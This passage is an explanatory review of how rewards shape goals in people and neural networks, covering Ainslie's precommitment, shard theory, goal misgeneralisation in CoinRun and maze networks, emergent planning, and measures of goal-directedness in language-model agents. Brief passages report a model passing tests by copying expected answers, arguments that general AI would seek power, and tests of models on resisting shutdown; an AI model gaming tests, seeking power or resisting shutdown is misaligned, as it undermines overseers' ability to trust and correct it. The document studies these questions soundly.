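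Strotz concluded that people who expect their preferences to reverse should either lock in their choice beforehand, which is called precommitment, or accept that they won't carry it out. Ainslie first demonstrated the reversal in pigeons, which preferred a smaller reward to a larger, later one when the smaller was about to arrive. Some of the pigeons also learned a response that committed them to the larger reward. The student could do the same on Monday by promising to spend Friday evening studying at a friend's house. Ainslie also mentions resisting temptation by avoiding thoughts of it or by arousing an emotion that opposes it.

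People can also restrain themselves with a personal rule. In Ainslie's theory, a rule works because the person treats each choice as evidence of what they will do in future. Suppose the student faces the same choice for four weeks and believes that going to this party means going to all of them. On Thursday, the four parties are worth 25 + 5.6 + 3.1 + 2.2 = 35.9, and the four exam results are worth 20 + 8.3 + 5.3 + 3.8 = 37.4. The student would go to the party if only this week mattered, but keeps the rule when all four weeks are at stake, because the exam results are worth more than the parties in the three later weeks.

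Once the party has started on Friday, the rule is no longer enough, because the parties are worth 61.9 and the exam results 43.6. A student who knows this should act on Thursday, while still resolved not to go, to put the party out of reach.

People can also reinterpret their rules. "No parties before an exam" is easier to keep than "only special parties", because almost any party can seem special when someone is tempted to go. Ainslie calls such a clear boundary a bright line, and gives the example of the line between smoking and not smoking at all. But he also thinks strict rules can make people compulsive, unable to enjoy the present or unwilling to notice their own lapses.

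Ainslie says his model has been only partly tested. He also claims that reward controls all learned behaviour, including conditioned responses. That claim is hard to reconcile with the pigeons that pecked a lit key and so lost their food, unless the pecking was itself rewarding.

### Self-control without a ranking

Koi (2026), in *Value-deflationist self-control*, defines self-control as what a person does to keep their behaviour in line with an intention when something else tempts them. On this definition, the person need not think the intention is good. Koi rejects the assumption, made by many philosophers, that self-control serves whichever option a person values more. Ainslie similarly thinks of self-control as a way to pursue larger, later rewards.

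The philosopher Alfred Mele describes a young man called Bruce who joins his friends in a burglary although he thinks he shouldn't. Bruce is frightened and needs self-control to go through with it. Koi adds the example of Jenny, a professional athlete who keeps up a painful training programme although she believes she should retire. Both use self-control to act against their own judgement.

Some people use self-control without judging either option to be better. Andy has time to wash either the dishes or his clothes. He thinks both are equally worthwhile and decides on the dishes, then feels like doing the laundry instead and has to make himself stick to his decision. Joanna wants to yell at her husband for inviting his racist cousin for the holidays. She thinks he deserves it, but also that it would be wrong to hurt him, and she can't rank the two options. She restrains herself and remains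 unsure whether this was right. Her preferences are incomplete, so no utility function represents them, but she can still form an intention and keep to it.

One objection is that all these people did have a ranking. Perhaps Bruce valued courage, or Andy valued not dithering. Koi replies that with enough imagination we can redescribe any choice so that it fits the person's ranking or goes against it. A dieter who refuses cake might really value the cake more and be giving in to social pressure to be thin. The twitching robot's utility function has the same defect, because we could invent one to fit any behaviour.

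Someone could also insist that people by definition prefer what they choose. Koi answers that all behaviour would then reflect a ranking, so having a ranking couldn't help to define self-control. This seems right, but it doesn't show that people's choices are inconsistent, and Koi's examples don't measure how often people act without a ranking. Koi thinks this is common, partly because conditions such as depression and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder can make it harder both to rank options and to keep to an aim.

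Koi also finds no evidence for a single faculty of willpower. A well-known theory held that self-control draws on a limited resource that runs down with use, but later experiments failed to replicate the effect. Self-control seems to depend on many different processes.

### Faithfulness without calculation

A woman who has promised to look after a friend's child for a month probably doesn't stop every hour to compare keeping the promise with everything else she could do. She sets an alarm for the end of the school day and has a rule never to leave the child alone in the house. She would also be ashamed to tell her friend that she had forgotten the promise. She may serve her friend very well without ever asking which action has the best expected consequences.

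Once she has set the alarm, we predict her behaviour better from the alarm and the rule than from a ranking of outcomes, as with the shopper who looks only at the first and last items in a catalogue. Maximising may still explain why she set it, since an alarm is a sensible choice for someone with a limited memory.

An agent can therefore be faithful to its principal's wishes even if its preferences are incomplete or briefly reverse. If it follows rules, it may be more faithful than an agent that reconsiders every choice, because it can keep to a rule when a fresh comparison would favour the temptation. Rules and cues are also easier for an outsider to check than a complete utility function.

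However, keeping to an aim in this way depends on whatever supports it. The woman might forget the child if her alarm broke, and the runner might stop running when she moves house. Other people are not always a reliable support either. Sheeran and Webb report that people are more likely to act on intentions based on their own beliefs than on those based on social pressure. If an intention is part of how someone wants to see themselves, they can become less likely to act on it once others notice it, because they already feel they have become that kind of person. The ability to keep to an intention is also just as useful for bad intentions, as Bruce shows.

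### Human values as evidence about learning

The alignment researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope think their field has given people too little attention. They use the example of a well-known problem in alignment theory, how to write a program that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Theorists chose diamond because it is easy to define, and often began with AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a reward-maximising agent. It is hard to make such an agent pursue real diamonds rather than the signals from its sensors.

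Turner and Pope point out that some people already care about diamonds. Something in their brains and experience must have produced this concern, so an explanation exists even if no one has found it. No such guarantee applies to the theorists' schemes for AIXI. Turner also expects the first artificial general intelligence to acquire values by a process more like learning in a human lifetime than anything in AIXI. If so, researchers should first find out how people come to value things in the world.

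The argument concerns learning within one lifetime, unlike a familiar comparison with evolution. Evolution favoured people who had many descendants, but people use contraception. Some researchers take this as a warning that trained systems will not want what their designers selected for. Turner gives this comparison little weight because no one plans to build an AI by rerunning evolution. He wants to know how fairly crude rewards, such as sweet tastes, lead a child to care about friends or dogs. He and Pope later developed an answer called shard theory.

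Critics reply that people don't learn their values from crude rewards alone. Evolution may have balanced many innate drives against one another over millions of years, and an AI system would have none of them. The salt-starved rats support this reply, since an innate mechanism made them seek something they had always found disgusting. Defenders of the argument answer that engineers built aircraft without repeating the evolution of birds. They add that if human values depend on special mechanisms, designers need to know what those are. This is a good reason to study people, but by giving it they concede that ordinary training might not produce similar values without those mechanisms.

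A second difficulty is that people's values vary widely, and many people are not good enough to serve as models for a powerful AI. Defenders find this variation encouraging because picking the best-aligned person out of a thousand takes only about ten successive halvings of the group (2¹⁰ = 1,024), and that person may be much better than average. If so little selection makes a large difference, more selection might produce further improvement. But we would have to identify the best person correctly, and people can hide their motives far better than guide dogs can.

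The most serious reply is that people may treat each other decently largely because they have similar amounts of power and may need each other's help. Most people treat animals much worse, and one critic would not expect a person who had always been able to destroy all opposition to have good values. Defenders point to parents, who have great power over their children and usually love them, and to people who give up meat for the sake of animals.

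Parents' love for their children is the more common example of care for the powerless, but it is also the most likely to depend on innate mechanisms, so it may be weak evidence about a system that lacks them. Concern for farm animals is less likely to have evolved for its own sake, which makes it better evidence that learning can extend care to the powerless. However, this concern is much rarer, and the people who have it do not hold unlimited power over anyone.

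## Does training give a neural network a goal or a set of learned responses?

How rewards shape what an agent pursues is much easier to study in artificial neural networks than in people, because researchers choose every reward, record everything the network does and can alter its internal workings. A network turns inputs into outputs using adjustable numbers called weights, often millions or billions of them, which change during training. Afterwards the network may pursue some outcome, or it may have a collection of responses that earned reward. As with the hungry rat at the lever, both can produce the same behaviour during training.

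### How a reward changes the weights

REINFORCE, the simplest method of this kind, lets the network try an action and then adjusts every weight:

change in weight = learning rate × reward × slope

The slope for each weight in the network measures how quickly the logarithm of the action's probability rises as that weight rises. A reward therefore strengthens whatever in the network favoured the action.

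Suppose a simulated mouse stands at a fork in a maze, and its network has only two inputs. The first is 1 if the cheese is to the right and −1 if it is to the left. The second encodes the direction of the maze's top-right corner in the same way. The network multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and applies the function σ from the pigeon model to get the probability of turning right. Both weights start at 0, so this probability starts at 0.5.

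The mouse turns right, finds the cheese and earns a reward of 10. In a network this simple, the slope is the input times the probability that the mouse would have turned the other way, which is 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, each weight rises by 0.1 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.5. At the next fork like this one, the mouse turns right with probability σ(1) = 0.73.

If the cheese is always in the top-right corner during training, the weights for the cheese and the corner rise together however long training lasts. When we then put the cheese on the left, the two cancel out and the mouse turns right half the time. But suppose the corner is easier to detect, so that its input is 2 instead of 1. The first reward then raises the corner's weight by 1, and the mouse turns towards the corner with probability σ(2 × 1 − 0.5) = 0.82. Although the mouse was rewarded for finding cheese, it prefers the corner because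 the network registers the corner more strongly.

Many current methods also subtract an estimate of future reward, so an action becomes more likely only if it turns out better than estimated. One part of the network, the critic, produces this estimate, and another part, the actor, selects actions.

### Is reward what the network seeks?

In the example, the reward of 10 only scaled an adjustment to the mouse's network, which never received the reward as an input. Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues more generally that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and that the trained network need not seek reward or even represent it.

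Turner imagines a person who presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the processes active in the robot at the time, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The robot may later discover that the button causes these changes, but it still has no obvious reason to seize the button, because no one has ever rewarded it for thinking about the button. A robot that cares about clearing rubbish might even avoid pressing the button, since doing so could train it to press buttons instead.

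One objection is that engineers keep the networks that earn the most reward, so they must end up with networks that seek reward. Turner replies that if reward always coincides with rubbish in the bin, this selection equally favours a network that seeks clean floors. Some learning algorithms have been proved to eventually find the policy with the highest reward, but the proofs generally assume that the agent tries everything, which real agents don't. For example, someone who never takes cocaine doesn't have the experience that would teach them to seek it.

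Turner limited his argument to methods like REINFORCE, in which the network is not designed to search for high-reward actions. According to the discussion thread *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer gwern disagreed and held that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. A commenter in the thread replied that Turner's argument fails even for the methods he chose, because of meta-learning, in which a network learns how to learn. For example, a network might play thousands of games, each with two new slot machines, and receive every payout as an input. No fixed choice of machine works across games, so training strengthens the tendency to follow the reward by returning to whichever machine has paid more.

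Turner has since accepted that he overlooked the fact that language models learn about reward from text before anyone trains them with it. They may therefore already produce thoughts about earning reward, and training could strengthen those thoughts. He still doubts that reward usually becomes the main goal. His criterion is whether an agent reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward. A model that passes a programming test by copying in the expected answers doesn't meet this criterion, because it may only have found an unintended way to pass.

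### Shard theory

According to Turner and Pope's shard theory, such training builds up "shards", which are influences on decisions that past rewards have shaped and that certain situations activate. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the research centre where Turner worked, gives the example of a person who finds a friend's smile rewarding. The smile strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke, and over time these thoughts form a "friendship" shard. The overview *Shard Theory* applies the idea to trained machines as well as people.

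In shard theory, shards compete by supporting some plans and opposing others. A child might have one shard for juice and another for friendship. The theory has no agreed equation, but we can illustrate this competition by multiplying each shard's activation by its support for a plan and adding the results.

| Plan | Support from juice shard | Support from friendship shard | Score when juice is in sight (activations 1 and 0.2) | Score when both are moderately active (0.6 and 0.6) |
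|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drink juice alone | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Play with a friend | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Visit a friend who has some juice | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

The child drinks alone when juice is in sight. When both shards are moderately active, the child chooses the compromise, even though it is not the top option for either shard. This is what bargaining between shards means.

If the activations never changed, this sum would be an ordinary utility function with a fixed trade-off between juice and company. Shard theory differs from a single-goal account because the activations depend on the situation, including details that don't affect what any plan would achieve. A carton on the table should attract the child more than one the child knows is in the fridge, even though both are equally good to drink. The theory also predicts that the circumstances in which an agent was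 rewarded will affect what it later pursues, and that someone could weaken one shard and leave the rest intact.

### The moved coin

A video game experiment shows how far a learned tendency can depart from the reward that produced it. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network to play CoinRun, in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The network received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. It trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 different levels, and in every level the character started on the left and the coin was at the far right.

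Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The network still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a network keeps its skills in a new situation but appears to use them for something other than what its training rewarded.

A network that ignores the coin will still pick it up whenever the coin is in its path. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with the standard training got the coin in 59.1% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. Even this small advantage might come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

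We could describe the network as having the goal of reaching the right-hand end, or as having a habit of moving right. Langosco and colleagues compared the network's critic with its actor. The critic's estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and a visible coin made no clear difference to them. When they made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin used to be. An agent that sought what its critic valued would have stopped there, but this one ran through the wall all 114 times it got that far. The same rewards had therefore given the actor and the critic different tendencies.

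In another of their games, a network earned reward only by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so almost any key was worth fetching. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it took detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it tried to reach the pictures in a corner of the screen that showed the keys it already had. A network that planned to open chests would have stopped collecting keys once it had enough.

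More varied training greatly reduces the problem. In Langosco and colleagues' experiment, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the network much better at pursuing it. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that agents learned to find the coin anywhere in a level if its position in training varied over the rightmost fifth. The mouse at the fork shows why this works. Each time it finds cheese by turning away from the corner, the reward strengthens the cheese's influence and weakens the corner's. But a designer has to know which two things to separate, which is much harder when the intended goal is honesty rather than a coin.

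### Two attractions in one maze

Langosco and colleagues also trained networks to find cheese in mazes. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues examined the inside of one of these networks in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), a project Turner supervised. The network had 3.5 million weights, and during its training the cheese was always somewhere in a five-by-five region at the top right of the maze.

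The researchers collected 5,239 runs in new mazes where the paths to the cheese and the corner separated at a fork. The network reached the cheese in about 71% of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model that used three distances between the cheese, the corner and the fork was right 82% of the time, so the network's destination wasn't purely random.

The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese helped to predict the mouse's choice even after Mini and colleagues controlled for the number of steps. This is hard to explain with a fixed ranking of cheese, corner and effort, because the mouse can't walk through walls. Under such a ranking, cheese that is close in a straight line but a long walk away should be no more attractive than other cheese the same walk away. Shard theory predicts this kind of influence, because cheese that appears nearby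 in the picture could activate cheese-seeking.

About halfway through, the network has 128 grids of internal values, called channels. Mini and colleagues found that high values in 11 of these channels marked the position of the cheese. They replaced the values in those 11 channels with values from another maze. This changed the network's most likely choice at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

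The researchers could also redirect the mouse by raising just one of the 32,768 values at that stage of the network. The mouse would then often ignore the real cheese and go to the matching part of the maze. This control was only partial, and raising a value in all 11 channels worked slightly better. Moving the real cheese worked better still, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it.

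In a further experiment, the researchers recorded how the network's internal values differed with and without cheese, then subtracted this difference from those values as the mouse moved. The mouse became less likely to head for the cheese. A similar adjustment made it more likely to head for the corner, and the two adjustments did not interfere with each other when combined. These results fit the idea of separate influences. However, adding the cheese difference did not increase cheese-seeking, and subtracting the corner difference did not reduce corner-seeking. If the influences simply added up, we would expect effects in both directions, unless they were already as strong as they could be.

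These results count against a single goal, but also against a mere list of reflexes, because altering one value could change the mouse's whole route. Mini and colleagues may not have changed what the network sought, however, since they found that subtracting the cheese difference often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. Similarly, moving a dog's bowl changes where the dog runs without changing its appetite.

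### Planning inside trained networks

None of these games required much foresight. Sokoban does, because the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that had learned the game over 250 million moves. Its training was model-free, meaning the engineers gave it no model of what its actions would do and no procedure for searching through them.

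Bush and colleagues counted the network as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences and acted on them. To look for plans, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the network's internal values. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. The probes did far better than similar ones given only the board, so the network itself must have computed much of this information.

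The predictions for separate squares joined up into routes from boxes to targets. The network extended these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and it replaced a short route with a longer one when the short one turned out to be blocked. The researchers could steer the agent's behaviour by altering these internal plans. The network also played better when it had extra time to compute before moving.

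This refutes the assumption that model-free training can produce only cached habits. The learner with one stored value for each action couldn't plan because it couldn't represent the future, but a large network can learn to plan. Bush and colleagues studied a single network, though, and its design suited the task. It ran three rounds of computation before each move, and its internal grid matched the squares of the board. The task also never changed, so the experiment doesn't show what such a network would plan for if boxes on targets no longer earned reward.

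Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but they can prepare for later words. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhyming couplets. After a line ending in "grab it", the model activated an internal representation of "rabbit" before writing the second line, and wrote a line that led up to that word. When the researchers suppressed this representation and inserted another, the line ended differently.

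A system can be predictable without planning. A program that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on doesn't plan, although anyone who inspects it can tell what it will print later. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) therefore counts a model as planning only if a representation of a future word causes the model to produce that word and to write something beforehand that makes the word fit.

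Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model must produce "an" before "accountant". The smallest models always produced "a". The largest model produced "an" in over 80% of the cases that needed it, and became less accurate when the researchers removed its representations of the coming word. Making these representations five times stronger often corrected the mistakes of middle-sized models.

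The same models planned much less in poetry. Hanna and Ameisen gave them 985 opening lines, and the larger models found a rhyme more than half the time. They often identified a rhyme in advance, but seldom shaped the rest of the line to lead up to it. *What's the plan?* used simpler methods and found that altering internal values could change the coming rhyme in many models. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) again distinguishes information that a probe can read from information that the model uses. It cites a finding that in most open models with up to 30 billion weights, an intervention changes the rhyme when it is made at the last word of the first line, but not at later points. Such a model may refer back to that word when it needs a rhyme, rather than choosing an ending before it starts the next line.

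Planning seems to increase with model size, so models larger than these probably plan more. Many models also write out their plans in words. But choosing "an" because "accountant" is coming requires foresight over only one or two words, so it isn't evidence of a goal that lasts from one conversation to the next.

### Why broad training may favour planning

A delivery robot in a town with 100 addresses could learn which way to turn at each address for each of the other 99 destinations, which would take 9,900 responses. It could also learn a map and work out each route when it needs one. If a road closes, a robot that plans this way has to change its map in one place, while a robot that learned the turns may have to relearn hundreds of them. This advantage grows as tasks become more varied, so training on many tasks may favour planners.

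In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) defend the common fear that an artificial general intelligence with the wrong goals would seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. They consider the objection that such a system might act on many competing heuristics, each active only in certain contexts, and so never pursue power without limit. They reply that "model-free" describes how training changes a network, not how the trained network chooses its actions, which may well involve planning. Because planning is so flexible and useful, they expect any system that deserves to be called generally intelligent to be capable of it, and a planner would notice that power is useful.

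The Sokoban network supports the claim that such training can produce planning. But the ability to plan doesn't give an agent a single goal. The delivery robot could use the same map to visit customers in the morning and to look for a charging point when its battery light comes on. Similarly, a network could plan well for whichever shard is active and drop the plan when the context changes. The greatest danger would be a shard that stayed active long enough for the network to carry out a harmful plan.

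Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add that even a system without planning could seek power, because training selects heuristics for being useful. This is plausible if gaining power was rewarded during training. They also cite a mathematical result that seeking power is optimal for most reward functions. That result concerns optimal policies, so we can infer little from it about a network that collects keys it doesn't need.

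### Telling the two accounts apart

Suppose the delivery robot always takes its parcels to a blue door. We can't tell from this behaviour whether it has one goal, a list of responses or several goals that depend on context, but these explanations lead to different predictions.

| Change | One goal | Learned responses | Several context-dependent goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the usual road | It finds another way to the door | It gets stuck or repeats its usual turns | It finds another way while the same goal is active |
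| Change a detail that affects no outcome, such as the colour of passing cars | It still goes to the door | It may take a wrong turn | It may set off for somewhere else |
| Alter its internal marker for the destination | It goes to the new place in every situation | At most, a few turns change | It goes to the new place in some situations |

An agent's behaviour alone can partly settle whether it has a goal or a set of learned responses. Langosco and colleagues proposed comparing how well two models explain an agent's path. In one, the agent is heading for some square on a grid, and in the other it reacts in a fixed way to whatever is in front of it. For paths leading straight to the wrong square, the method gave a probability of over 99.9% that the agent was goal-seeking. For paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route, the probability was about 7%. However, Langosco and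 colleagues constructed these paths themselves on a small grid, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. A high probability also doesn't show that the agent would head for the same square in a different context.

Altering the internal marker is more informative, provided we can distinguish the network's goal from its beliefs. If an edit changes the robot's belief about which street the blue door is in, the robot will go to the wrong street with its goal unchanged. Editing the goal should instead send the robot somewhere else while leaving its belief about the door's location intact. It might, for example, use the door as a landmark on the way there.

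## How goal-directed and consistent are language-model agents?

A language-model agent is a language model that acts over many steps. It might run some code, read the result and decide what to do next. The mouse in the maze acquired its tendencies entirely from training, but a language-model agent usually gets its goal from a written instruction. We can therefore ask how fully and how consistently it works towards a goal we chose.

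### Using the abilities it has

An agent that fails at a task may lack the skill for it, or may have the skill and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate these. They define goal-directedness as how far an agent uses its abilities towards the goal it has received, and measure it with three average scores on the same task:

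goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (full-ability score − random score)

The full-ability score is what the agent would achieve if it used all its relevant skills. An agent that does as well as its skills allow gets 1, even if it does the task badly, and an agent that acts at random gets 0.

The tasks involve simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall. In one task, the agent has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error of about 10% of the block's height, so a careful agent measures several times. Everitt and colleagues separately asked each model to estimate the height of a single block, which showed how well it could measure. They then simulated the towers it would have built if it had measured every block that well.

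Suppose there are four blocks. Two blocks chosen at random make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the two tallest make one of 17 cm. If a model measures the blocks well enough to reach 16.8 cm, but its towers average only 16.2 cm, its goal-directedness is (16.2 − 15) / (16.8 − 15) = 0.67.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in March and April 2025. Most scored below 1 on the tower task, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were close enough to 1 that the difference could be due to chance. Every model measured each block fewer times when it had to build something than when measuring was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure several times, and started building anyway.

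Goal-directedness differed from skill. In another task, the agent had to build two towers of similar height while the simulation sometimes replaced its actions with random ones. No model did this perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had very high goal-directedness because they did about as well as their skills allowed. GPT-4o could build a specified arrangement almost perfectly but did no better than the others on the larger task, so its goal-directedness was lower. The models' ranking was similar across all four tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly general trait. When Everitt and colleagues encouraged Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", its towers improved but remained well below what its skills allowed.

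A low score doesn't show that an agent is non-rational. Engineers may have trained these models to finish promptly and keep their output short. An expected-utility maximiser that valued short answers as well as tall towers would also measure less often. Everitt and colleagues accept that such background goals could lower the scores, and compare these goals to an animal's need to save energy.

A high score doesn't rule out habit. Everitt and colleagues also counted measurements as a sign of persistence, but some weaker models got stuck in a loop and kept producing the same output, so a high count may not reflect deliberate effort. The researchers never made tall towers worthless to see whether the models would stop building them, so even a model that scored 1 might keep building them when the goal no longer mattered.

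### The map inside an agent

An agent that makes a bad move may be pursuing the right goal with a mistaken picture of its surroundings. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked inside OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B for its representation of a maze. The model received the maze as text, with every square visible, and had to reach a goal square one move at a time.

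About 97% of the model's moves were optimal in 7-by-7 mazes and 79% in 15-by-15 mazes. Rotating or reflecting the maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. The model therefore wasn't relying on a fixed direction, unlike the CoinRun network, which kept running to the right.

Objects that only looked useful affected the agent's behaviour. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the agent still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it closer to the key. In another set of mazes, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one contained a useless key. The agent picked up that key in 67% of runs and reached the goal in 71%, compared with 76% in the same mazes without a key.

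Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. If so, the key resembles the Brelands' rolling capsules, since a familiar object drew the agent away from its task. But the effect was much weaker, and the agent still reached the goal in almost 99% of runs in the mazes where the door was missing.

The researchers trained probes on the network's internal activations to find how the agent represented the maze. The best probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly. It usually placed the agent and the goal near their true positions but was poor at locating walls. The researchers then worked out the best moves on this decoded map. On average, 58% of the agent's moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the decoded map.

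This suggests that many of the agent's errors came from an inaccurate map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. However, the figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because an agent has only four possible moves and one or two of them are often optimal. Even with an inaccurate map, many of the errors would look sensible by chance. In the mazes with the most walls, the figure was only 37%.

The probes also found traces of plans. Before the model wrote out its reasoning, a probe could predict all of its next five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. After the model had finished reasoning, probes were worse at recovering the map but better at predicting the next move (66% correct, up from 42%). The reasoning seems to turn information about the maze into a decision about the next move.

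However, a probe can read information that the agent doesn't use. When Arghal and colleagues replaced the values in a single layer of the network with values from a maze where the agent or goal was elsewhere, the agent's choices did not change. Replacing values had an effect only when they did it in every layer at once. The evidence that the decoded map guides the agent is therefore weaker than that from the cheese network, where changing one value could redirect the mouse.

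### Who decides what the goal is?

Arghal and colleagues could call a move wrong because they had set the goal themselves. Goal-directedness is harder to measure when no one knows the goal, and Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that it cannot be measured objectively.

MacDermott and colleagues define a system as goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming that it maximises that function. Rajcic and Søgaard object with the example of a mouse that will end up in a black hole whichever way it goes. If the mouse wants to reach the black hole, every route is equally good, so wandering at random looks the same as pursuing that goal. MacDermott and colleagues can partly answer this objection, because on their definition a system can't be goal-directed towards something it can't affect. But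 whether the mouse affects the outcome may depend on how we describe the outcome.

A more common difficulty is that several goals can explain the same behaviour. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that piece, any cheese or to stop being hungry. Goals are even harder to infer when agents interact. If two mice are racing for the cheese and one turns away, it may be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell. The other mouse's best move depends on which is true, and calculating it becomes impractical as the number of possible decisions grows.

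Looking inside the agent may not avoid these problems. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that goals have a recognisable form there. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that networks can implement the same goal in so many ways that most pairs of goals become indistinguishable.

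This conclusion seems too strong. Running one of those networks on a few examples would probably reveal its task, so the weights do contain the information, even if that classifier couldn't extract it. Reading a goal from the weights of many separate networks is a different problem from finding a marker inside one network, as Mini and colleagues did with the cheese.

The argument about descriptions is more convincing, although the choice of description doesn't make everything subjective. We can offer the mouse bread, or feed it before the test, and each of the three goals predicts a different result. The observer chooses which goals to compare, but how well each predicts the mouse's behaviour is a matter of fact. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers state their assumptions, and recommend watching agents interact in realistic simulations.

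### Consistent and inconsistent errors

An agent can also fail in a way that fits no goal at all. If an agent makes the same mistake every time, it may be pursuing the wrong goal. If it makes a different mistake each time, a single wrong goal is a poor explanation. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is of each kind, by giving it the same task many times and splitting its error into two parts:

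error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average result and the correct one. Variance measures how much its results differ between attempts. Error incoherence is the share of the model's error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always fails in the same way, and approaches 1 if its failures are random.

The programming experiments used SWE-bench, a set of real software problems with automatic tests that check each solution. Suppose a problem has four tests, each scored 1 if the agent's code passes and 0 if it fails. Two agents each make four attempts and fail one test per attempt.

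| | Agent A always fails the fourth test | Agent B fails a different test each time |
|---|---|---|
| Average result on the four tests | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 |
| Error | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Bias² | (0 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.25 | (1 − 0.75)² = 0.0625 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875 |
| Error incoherence | 0 | 0.1875/0.25 = 0.75 |

Both agents fail a quarter of the tests. Agent A may have misunderstood what the fourth test requires, and we can expect it to fail that test again. Agent B can pass each test, but we can't predict which one it will fail next.

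Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included programming, multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, and questions about risky behaviour such as resisting being switched off. According to their research summary, these were leading models in the summer of 2025, so the systems tested are now more than a year old.

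The clearest finding was that error incoherence rises with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it takes. This could be because models reason longer about hard questions and make less consistent errors on them, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer than usual reasoning had much higher error incoherence than shorter ones, but about the same accuracy. On one open-ended question about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time.

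Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and slightly less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In another experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step to the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks had less bias and less variance, but bias fell faster, meaning that they learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

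Hägele and colleagues also report a survey in which one group of people ranked animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. The entities that seemed more intelligent to the first group tended to seem less coherent to the second.

Combining attempts can improve consistency. When the researchers averaged o4-mini's answers to multiple-choice questions, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, and bias stayed the same. A larger reasoning budget also slightly reduced error incoherence in most models. But an agent that acts in the world often can't average its attempts, because an action such as deleting a file can't be repeated and averaged.

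Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of future AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal that no one trained. Their example is an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. They don't expect such inconsistency to protect us from badly chosen training goals. If engineers reward the wrong thing, a more capable model should pursue it more consistently, and most of its error would come from bias.

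### What the measure leaves out

RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that a model can have very little error and still count as highly incoherent. If an agent passes a programming test with probability *p*, its error on that test is 1 − *p*, its bias² is (1 − *p*)² and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Its error incoherence, which is variance divided by error, is therefore *p*. An agent that passes every test 99.9% of the time has an error incoherence of 0.999, while a broken model that always gives the same wrong answer has an error incoherence of 0.

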